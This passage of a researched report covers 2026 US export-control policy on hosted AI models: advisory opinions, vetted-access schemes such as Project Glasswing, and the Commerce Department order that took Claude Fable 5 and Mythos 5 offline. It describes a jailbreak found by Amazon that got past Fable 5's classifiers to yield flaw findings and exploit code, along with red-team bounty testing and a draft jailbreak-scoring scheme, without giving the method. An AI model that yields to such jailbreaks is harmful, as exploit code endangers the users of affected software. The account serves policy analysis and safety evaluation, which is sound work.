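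Renting also gives the cloud company only limited control. It can stop a training run halfway, but closing the account achieves little once the customer has downloaded the finished weights.

Heim and Egan also wanted cloud companies to report every six months how much computing power they had contracted to each region. A sudden rise in small jobs from China, for example, might mean that developers were splitting up a large training run to avoid detection.

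US export law applied most clearly to shipped chips, which are harder to control than rented computing power. The government had long held that renting out computing power was not an export.

### Three advisory opinions

In January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) issued an advisory opinion, which is an agency's written answer to a question about how its rules apply. It advised that a company providing computing capacity is not subject to the export rules, because it does not send the user any goods, software or technology. The company therefore does not have to ask about the user's nationality. If the user exports the results of its work, the company is not the exporter, because the user receives the main benefit.

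The bureau attached two conditions. A provider that sends controlled software or unpublished technical instructions to the user is exporting them. An American provider also needs a licence if it knows that its service will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that the service will do so.

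In a second opinion, in January 2011, the bureau concluded that employing foreign IT staff did not make a cloud company a "deemed exporter". Nixon Peabody (2011), a law firm, observed that the first two opinions put the burden of compliance on the cloud customer, not the provider.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software that people use online without downloading. A foreign user sends data to an American server, where the software processes it, and receives the results. Since the software never leaves the server, the bureau found no export of software, even when a foreign government uses restricted encryption software this way. It added that an export of technology might still occur.

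Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* calls this a literalist view. Someone abroad who uses Photoshop on a remote server can do everything they could do with a copy on their own computer, with only a slight delay. If export controls are meant to deny people a capability, it seems odd that whether they apply should depend on where the file is stored.

### Applying the opinions to a hosted model

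Suppose an engineer in Germany sends Claude a program and asks it to find security flaws. Claude runs on a server in Virginia. Under the 2009 opinion, providing the computing power is not an export. Under the 2014 opinion, letting the engineer use the software is not an export either, because the weights and source code stay in Virginia.

Claude's answer might still count as exported technology if it explained how to make a controlled product, a possibility that the 2014 opinion left open. A list of flaws in the engineer's own program fits that category less easily. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some item, so an official would have to identify the item for which the list was needed.

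But the comparison with ordinary cloud computing is imperfect. The 2009 request described a service whose operator could not see what program the customer was running, and the bureau warned that different facts might lead to different obligations. The operator of a hosted model processes all of a customer's prompts and may scan them for misuse. If the operator learns from a scan that a customer is probably working on a biological weapon, it may have the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement.

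The opinions are also the bureau's interpretation of its own rules, not an act of Congress. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq (2026), notes that companies have widely relied on the opinions, which are still on the bureau's website. But in a June 2026 letter to Anthropic, the Commerce Department treated remote access to a model as an export.

### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department clearer authority. It would extend export controls to "remote access", which includes a foreign person's use over a network of an item under US jurisdiction, according to the official summary on Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) explains that foreign entities would need a licence from the bureau to use controlled items this way.

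The effect on rented chips would be fairly simple because advanced AI chips are already controlled items. The department could require a licence before a Chinese company used them over the internet. For a hosted model, the department would also have to establish that the model is a controlled item. Mayer Brown says that, before the letter to Anthropic, the department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

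Mayer Brown also argues that the bill's existence suggests the bureau lacks this power under current law. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power an agency already claims.

The bill would leave unsolved the problem of identifying foreign customers. A licence requirement for foreigners only works if the provider knows which customers are foreign, and the 2024 proposal to make cloud companies find out appears never to have taken effect.

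The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill introduced by Senator David McCormick in December 2025. In August 2026, the tracking site PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* page still showed the House bill there.

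## April to early June 2026: AI companies limit their strongest models to vetted users

In April 2026, the bill on remote access was still in the Senate, and no American law clearly required companies to approve the people who sent prompts to their models. Anthropic began approving users anyway for its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. It decided not to sell the model to the public because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software and writing exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in). A week later, OpenAI began requiring identity checks for access to a security model of its own.

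Both companies wanted the people who fix software to have these abilities before criminals did. Anthropic chose which organisations to admit, while OpenAI let people apply.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced its scheme, Project Glasswing, on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that in the preceding weeks the company had used the model to find thousands of software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to that machine. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. Automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem.

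The eleven launch partners included AWS, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It chose them itself, although open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme.

Partners were to use the model for defence, such as scanning their own code or simulating attacks on their own systems. Anthropic also expected them to share what they learned with each other where possible. In return, it promised up to $100 million in free usage, an average of about $2 million for each of the first 50 or so organisations. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens they sent in and $125 per million the model produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

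On 2 June, Anthropic extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on each partner's code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Each new participant had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The announcement does not list these requirements, so outsiders cannot judge how well they would protect against a stolen password or a dishonest employee at an approved company.

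### What partners could tell others

Many companies build their products from the same software components. If a bank in the programme found a flaw in one of them, a hospital outside the programme might have the same flaw and need a warning. At first, the partners' agreements with Anthropic restricted such warnings. Anthropic said partners had initially asked for confidentiality, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

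Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, objected in a letter that nobody should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks, according to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone's on notice*. In the same letter, he urged OpenAI and other developers with similar programmes to allow such warnings, according to his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*.

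Anthropic loosened the terms in May to let partners share findings with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the press and the public, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. Partners still had to follow the industry's custom of giving a software maker time to fix a flaw, usually 90 days, before publishing the details.

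### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI had started Trusted Access for Cyber in February. OpenAI said that people who verified their identity met fewer refusals and other obstacles when using its models for security work, and that a few organisations could use more permissive models. On 14 April, the company added higher tiers for users willing to provide more proof that they defended computer systems for a living. Those in the highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a less restricted model trained for security work.

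To pass the basic check, individuals submit a photo of a government ID, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Persona, the contractor that also handles Anthropic's identity checks, processes the photo. Businesses ask their OpenAI representative for access. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

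OpenAI presented this as a matter of principle. It preferred automated checks to manual decisions and did not think it appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", according to a statement in Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program*. But basic access was more open than access to the best tools, which still required a further application form, and Willison doubted that this was very different from Glasswing.

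An identity document also proves only who someone is. It gives investigators a name if something goes wrong, but doesn't show what the person will do with a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI therefore monitored use as well, which is harder when a customer comes through another company. According to the website Botcrawl, OpenAI warned that it might limit its more permissive models for customers whose prompts it did not keep and on third-party platforms, where it knows less about the user and the purpose of a request.

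When OpenAI added GPT-5.5 to the programme, it recommended that model, with its safeguards against misuse, to most defensive teams. OpenAI says it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber separately.

### Getting Mythos through a cloud platform

Glasswing partners could use Mythos Preview directly from Anthropic or through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. Of the three cloud companies, AWS and Microsoft described their terms most fully, in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) and *Claude Mythos Preview (gated research preview)* (2026) respectively. The shortest description is in *Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), a brief announcement by Gerstenhaber, a Google Cloud vice-president.

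| | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could use Mythos Preview | Organisations on an allow-list | A "select group" of customers | Customers accepted by Anthropic |
| Who made the decision | Not stated | Not stated | Anthropic alone |
| How approved users signed in | API key, in AWS's setup guide | Not stated | Microsoft Entra ID only |
| Where the model processed data | Northern Virginia | Not stated | US, Europe, Asia and Australia |

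Only Microsoft said explicitly who approved customers, stating that access was "solely at Anthropic's discretion". AWS described the cautious release as a joint approach with Anthropic, and had its account teams contact the organisations on the list. In *Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic directed customers interested in that later model to their account team at Anthropic, AWS or Google Cloud. It is not clear whether the cloud companies' account teams had any say in approving customers.

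The platforms also differed in how they recognised an approved customer. The setup guide in AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview* had customers create a long-term API key, a kind of password that a program sends with each request. Anyone who copies such a key can use it until it expires or the customer cancels it. For Mythos, Microsoft required Entra ID, its sign-in system for organisations, and did not accept API keys. Entra ID is a stronger safeguard because it lets an administrator control access centrally, although a sign-in can represent a program instead of a person.

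Microsoft's general conditions for Claude models excluded some customers before any vetting for Mythos. According to Microsoft, a customer needed a paid account in a country where Anthropic sold the models. Student, free-trial and startup-credit accounts did not qualify, nor did subscriptions through Cloud Solution Providers, which resell Microsoft's services. Excluding resellers removes one layer that can hide a user's identity, though Microsoft does not give this as the reason.

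On Bedrock, Mythos ran in a single region, and AWS did not route requests elsewhere when that region was busy. This restricted where the computing took place but did not restrict where customers were located. On Foundry, Anthropic could process data on several continents but would store it only in the United States, which could be a problem for a foreign bank or hospital whose regulator objects to storing data there.

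The data-sharing condition that AWS set for Fable 5 in June also applied to Mythos 5, according to AWS's *Claude Mythos 5*. At launch, customers could accept it only by sending a command. AWS warned that prompts and answers would then leave its security boundary. For a company that used Bedrock to keep its code inside AWS, this removed one of the main reasons for choosing Bedrock.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

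On 2 June, Anthropic said that it lacked safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that had them. On 9 June, it judged its safeguards ready and released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for approved users.

Separate AI systems called classifiers check each prompt sent to Fable 5. If the request concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. The classifiers also check for distillation, the use of Claude's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers strict enough to catch some harmless requests. It reported that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the switch in early data.

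For example, a programmer at an online shop could use the full ability of the new model, Fable 5, to redesign the checkout page. If the programmer then asked for an exploit to test the page's security, Opus 4.8 would respond instead. A Glasswing partner could get an answer to the same request from Mythos 5, the stronger model.

The arrangement varied by platform. Microsoft said that on Foundry the request could end in a refusal, and that customers were not charged for the refused prompt. Some customers did not get immediate access at general release. AWS enabled Fable 5 gradually, based partly on customers' existing use of Bedrock, and pay-as-you-go customers on Foundry started with a quota of zero.

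Everyone who already had access to Mythos Preview could move to Mythos 5 at less than half the price. AWS (2026) called these customers a small group. Microsoft described the model as "intended for internal, defensive use", which seems to rule out building it into a product for other companies. Anthropic planned to admit more partners in consultation with the US government, but both versions went offline later in June because of an export control order.

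With two versions, people need approval only to use the model without the classifiers blocking their requests. Most people don't need an identity check, since they never ask about exploits or viruses. But anyone who can get past the classifiers gets much of what approved users have, without approval.

After testing the safeguards, Anthropic concluded that breaking them was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". It offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a single trick that unlocks forbidden answers in general, but they found none in more than 1,000 hours of attempts. An outside partner tried 30 publicly known tricks, and Fable 5 complied with no harmful single-prompt requests. However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test.

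The classifiers also hinder defenders. With them on, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. A small company's security team therefore gained little from the general release in cybersecurity, the area where Glasswing partners gained most.

### Access for biologists

Anthropic restricted biology more broadly than before because it was no longer sure that blocking a few questions about weapons was enough. One test involved a harmless type of virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus.

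As a result, Opus 4.8 answered most of the biology and chemistry questions that people put to Fable 5, including those from ordinary medical researchers. Under a separate scheme, Anthropic planned to let a small number of researchers from a range of life science organisations use Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards. The cybersecurity safeguards would stay on; a biologist whom Anthropic trusts to work on viruses has no obvious need to write exploits.

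By November 2026, life scientists could apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### What the defenders achieved

The main argument for restricted access is that it gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

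In about six weeks, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to the 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. The Firefox comparison was not controlled, and Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

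Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects gives a better idea of the model's accuracy. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 (91%) were real, but only 1,094 (62%) were as severe as the model had estimated.

Repairs were much slower. Maintainers had fixed 75 (14%) of the estimated 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. A severe flaw took two weeks on average to fix. Anthropic points out that most of the usual 90-day period still remained and that it had probably missed some unannounced fixes. It also acknowledges that maintainers, many of them volunteers, were overloaded. Some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

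These results weaken the argument for restricted access but do not refute it. A head start protects people only if they install patches before attackers find the same flaws. In May there were too few people to check and fix code, so giving the model to more organisations would not by itself have eased the volunteers' workload.

Companies repairing their own code fixed flaws faster, even with a model that anyone could buy. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product, used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they were faster largely because they did not have to wait for volunteers. No one has published a figure for how many attacks the restriction itself prevented, and one would be hard to produce.

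### Who was left out

By early June, Anthropic had announced places in Glasswing for about 200 organisations. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if only 100,000 needed them, Glasswing would have reached about one in 500.

The Next Web reports that critics complained that the first 40 to 50 organisations could see what Mythos revealed before everyone else. Giving them early access made sense for protecting the most people quickly, because a repair to a common operating system helps everyone who uses it. It does much less to protect a small company's own software, which nobody else will scan.

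Large American banks with access to Mythos passed findings on to community and regional banks without it, according to Quartz (2026). The findings would help a regional bank that used the same commercial software as a larger one, but a regional bank that had written its own payment system would still need someone to examine the code.

Foreign institutions had particular reason to worry because all eleven launch partners were headquartered in the United States. Tech Brew reports that OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI offered alternatives to organisations, including European banks, that wanted Mythos but could not get it. So a restriction by one developer can send customers to its competitors, and it delays the spread of a capability only while they lack it or restrict it too. ITPro notes another suspicion, that Anthropic's caution was partly marketing.

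The scheme was built around organisations, which put independent researchers at a disadvantage. They could go through OpenAI's checks for individuals or, by late May, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which let security professionals use Anthropic's public models without some of the safeguards. The programme did not include Mythos at the time.

Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach on 6 October, when it expanded the Cyber Verification Program into three tiers and let security teams apply for the one that suited their work. Every tier included a Mythos model, and existing Glasswing members moved into a tier called Specialized Access.

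## June 2026: an export control order takes two models offline

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model. Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June, the department exempted about 100 American organisations for Mythos 5 only. It withdrew the whole order on 30 June.

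### Amazon's warning

The episode began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and resells its models, tested Fable 5. They found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Amazon promptly told Anthropic. The government found out partly by chance, according to Fortune (2026), which cites two people familiar with Amazon. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged Jassy to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. Other technology leaders also raised concerns with officials that week, according to a Reuters report published by Arab News, *Amazon voiced concerns about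 Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026).

Early on 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller mentioned a "national security threat" but gave no details. Anthropic kept the models running until a written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., the time given in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

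### The first letter

The order was an is-informed letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a licence for specified exports. Such a letter takes effect without the public consultation that normally comes before a new regulation. The department had regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

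Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic went much further, requiring a licence to export the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order included deemed exports, so it also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

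Anthropic could apply for licences through the Commerce Department's ordinary online portal, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. That procedure suits a company sending a shipment to a known buyer, but Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people.

### Why Americans lost access as well

To keep serving American citizens and permanent residents, Anthropic would have needed to know each user's citizenship and immigration status. It said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately.

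The information that online services usually hold would not have established users' nationality. A location filter would have blocked Americans abroad and admitted foreigners in the United States. Anthropic already asked some users for identity documents, but an American driving licence does not prove citizenship, because foreigners living in the United States can hold one.

Business accounts made the problem harder. Suppose the hospital that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock employs a German engineer on a temporary visa. The hospital knows the engineer's status from its employment records, but neither AWS nor Anthropic does. Anthropic could have asked business customers to promise to exclude foreign staff, but collecting those promises would have taken time. The hospital also could not easily have made such a promise on behalf of patients who used its chatbot.

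Anthropic may have done more than the law required. Lutnick's letter restricted exports of "the Mythos or Fable models", and a company could argue that answering a prompt does not export a model. The Commerce Department's advisory opinions on remote access support that argument. But Anthropic would have risked criminal penalties by testing it, and officials had already asked for a complete withdrawal. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) adds that a complete shutdown may have served a political purpose.

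Lutnick wrote only to Anthropic, but customers of every cloud platform lost the models. Anthropic could switch the models off on the platforms where it runs them itself, but AWS presumably had to switch them off on Bedrock. American customers lost access no matter how much their cloud provider knew about them.

Customers could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8, since Anthropic's other models kept working, or switch to another developer. Their contracts were often little help. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by lawyers who represented an affected customer, explains that contracts typically offer credits for short outages and may let a customer leave after a very long one, but the length of this shutdown fell between the two.

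### The dispute over the danger

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the administration's side on 13 June. He said a trusted partner had demonstrated the jailbreak and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw Fable 5. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Sacks also claimed that the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon", as quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026).

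*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also lists unauthorised Chinese access among the reported reasons for the order. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), US officials were concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

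Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws. It later reported that several less capable models found the same flaws, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code that exploited one of the flaws. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

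If Anthropic's tests are right, the results in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere, including from a Chinese model. The tests are weaker evidence about what the same method might have extracted from Fable 5 when applied to other software. Anthropic says the method exposed no ability unique to Mythos. It also says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That makes it harder to understand why the department needed to stop everyone from using the model, although officials may have had intelligence they did not share.

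The claim that Anthropic refused to withdraw the model is easier to accept. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw it voluntarily. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the evidence justified the request. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that no developer could currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, companies would have to stop releasing new ones.

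Some observers suspected that the order was meant to punish Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses of its models. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. This is a reason to ask for the technical evidence, but it does not prove that the order was a punishment.

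In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected that the June order lacked such a process. Days before the statement, Amodei had proposed a similar blocking power, based on third-party assessments and with protection against political favouritism.

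### A list of about 100 organisations

After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations listed in Annex A and for their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use the model again. Semafor reports that the list contained more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic described them as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

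The second letter avoided the problem that had caused the shutdown, because Anthropic no longer had to check the nationality of employees of the listed organisations. Each employer would decide which of its staff got access. But the exemption, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes it, mentions only employees, so a foreign contractor working at a listed hospital might still have needed a licence.

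The list also had only about half as many organisations as Project Glasswing. Foreign partners still had no access, and European officials told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. There were no public criteria for which organisations were included, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. Approved organisations could therefore regain the version with fewer safeguards while the public still had no access to Fable 5, which had more. This makes sense if the government trusted the approved users more than it trusted Fable 5's safeguards.

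### The controls end, with conditions

On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, including for deemed exports (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). In return, Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

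Spencer Fane points out that the letter contained no criteria for doing so, no right to a hearing or an appeal, and no protection for Anthropic's customers. Customers therefore could not judge how likely another shutdown was. The full terms of the commitments remained private.

In a published outline of its plans, Anthropic said it would give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards to test before a broad release. It also said it would tell officials about serious jailbreaks and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

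It had also trained a new classifier that blocked the method described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. But the classifier blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so satisfying the government inconvenienced programmers who had no interest in hacking.

Anthropic began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score jailbreaks. Its draft uses four criteria:

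- how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond what existing tools provide
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how much skill and effort an attacker would need to use it
- how easily someone could discover or obtain it

Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion if, as Anthropic says, weaker models could do the same things. A shared scale would have let the two sides state their disagreement more precisely than "minor findings" against "cyber weapon", though it would not have determined when Lutnick should act.

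### When service returned

Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own website and developer platform on 1 July, and promised to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible. The model was at least partly working on AWS's Bedrock service the same day. A tester at the Japanese company Classmethod got an answer from it at 15:50 Japanese time, according to the company's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

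That request used a setting that keeps processing in the United States. A setting that can send requests anywhere in the world returned errors, and one of Bedrock's two technical entry points could not find the model. Bedrock customers may therefore have regained service at different times, depending on how they had set up their software. AWS now listed Fable 5 in five regions, up from two before the shutdown.

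It is unclear exactly when the two models returned to Claude Platform on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic added a notice on 1 July that access to both models had returned, but did not name the platforms.

Not every earlier partner regained access to Mythos 5 as soon as the licence requirement ended. On 30 June, Anthropic said it was still working with the government to expand access to other Glasswing members in the United States and abroad. Anthropic no longer legally needed Lutnick's permission to give those members access, but it continued to consult officials about them.

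### How long the shutdown lasted

News reports disagree on how long the episode lasted, with figures ranging from six to 23 days. Bove describes a two-week standoff, while The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* and DW put it at about three weeks. Spencer Fane and Baran count 18 days. The dates in Lutnick's letters and Anthropic's announcements indicate that the export controls lasted 18 days and that Fable 5 was unavailable for slightly longer.

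| What was restricted or unavailable | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports of Fable 5 without a licence | 12 June | 30 June | 18 days |
| Fable 5 on Bedrock | 12 June, about 10 p.m. in Washington | By 1 July, 2:50 a.m. in Washington | At most about 18 days and 5 hours |
| Mythos 5 for organisations on the government's list | 12 June | 26 June or soon after | At least about 14 days |

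The Bedrock end time is that of Classmethod's successful test, so some customers may have got the model back earlier and others later.

TheNote's *Claude Fable 5 Global Access Restored* reports that the department withdrew the controls on 4 July and that service returned on 5 July. Lutnick's letter and Classmethod's test contradict this.

The six-day figure comes from Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Regulation News Today*, which reported that both models returned around 18 June with mandatory identity checks and blocking by nationality. It attributed this to Anthropic but said the link to the announcement was broken and nobody had independently confirmed the details. The date cannot be right, because Lutnick left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place on 26 June.

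It is almost certainly wrong about the nationality checks too. Anthropic announced on 30 June that Fable 5 would be available "to users globally" and mentioned no new check. Lutnick had removed the requirement for foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, so Anthropic no longer had a reason under the order to sort users by nationality. Classmethod's tester in Japan used the model with account settings from before the shutdown.

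### Whether the order was lawful

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence for specific exports that pose an unacceptable risk of reaching a military-intelligence service in a country such as China or Russia.

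Either provision applies only if export law controls the model. The export lawyer Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the government's case that the rules have always covered software and intangible technology, and that a frontier model is a good example of a civilian product with military uses. But Mayer Brown, in its analysis on Mondaq, objects that under the legal definition of technology, Lutnick had to identify the item for which the models were supposedly required, and he never did.

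Rozenshtein offers a partial answer. Export rules already cover some equipment and software for cyberattacks, so a model's instructions for building or using such tools might count as controlled technology. This argument could justify blocking those instructions. It gives much less support for blocking a foreign lawyer who wants a contract summarised, unless the safeguards are too weak for the department to rely on them to separate the two kinds of request.

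The government must also show that using a model remotely counts as an export. This is easiest to show for the weights, since giving them to a foreign employee would transfer the technology itself. For customers who only send prompts, the department's own advisory opinions suggest that remote use is not an export. Reddie describes the difficulty as capability crossing a border while the technology stays in the country.

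Section 744.22 is a further problem because it concerns particular countries and military-intelligence users. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the department some factual basis for worrying about such users, but it finds no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person in every country. If the department argued that an enemy might pose as a Canadian customer or get access through one, that would be a reason for better checks on Canadian customers, but a weak basis for treating all of them as a military-intelligence risk.

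Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House also questioned the procedure in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026). They asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and notified the public, as they believed section 4817 required, before treating the models as an emerging technology. They also asked to see the technical evaluations behind the order and whether other models had the same abilities. The department's best reply on procedure is probably that an interim control would be of little use in an emergency if it had to wait for a long public process.

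The government's legal position therefore looks strongest for the transfer of weights to foreign employees and weakest for ordinary prompts from customers in friendly countries. Anthropic shut down the service because it had to exclude those customers, who far outnumbered the foreign employees.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawsuits, sued the government in a federal court in Washington. Legion had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction to stop officials from enforcing it, according to The Next Web (2026).

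MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and called the model integral to its platform. Legion argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act allow. The suit showed how an order to one developer could harm an American business that had done nothing wrong and had no part in the negotiations.

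Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reported the dismissal on 31 July. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The court never ruled on that question, so Lutnick's reading of the export rules remains untested. Any other developer that receives a similar letter from the department will face the same choice between obeying at once and risking penalties to challenge it.

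## June to September 2026: the government takes part in choosing early users

On 2 June, ten days before the Commerce Department's first letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a milder way for officials to influence who used dangerous models. Developers can show their strongest models to the government early and choose the first outside users together with officials. The order describes this process as voluntary.

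### What section 3 provides

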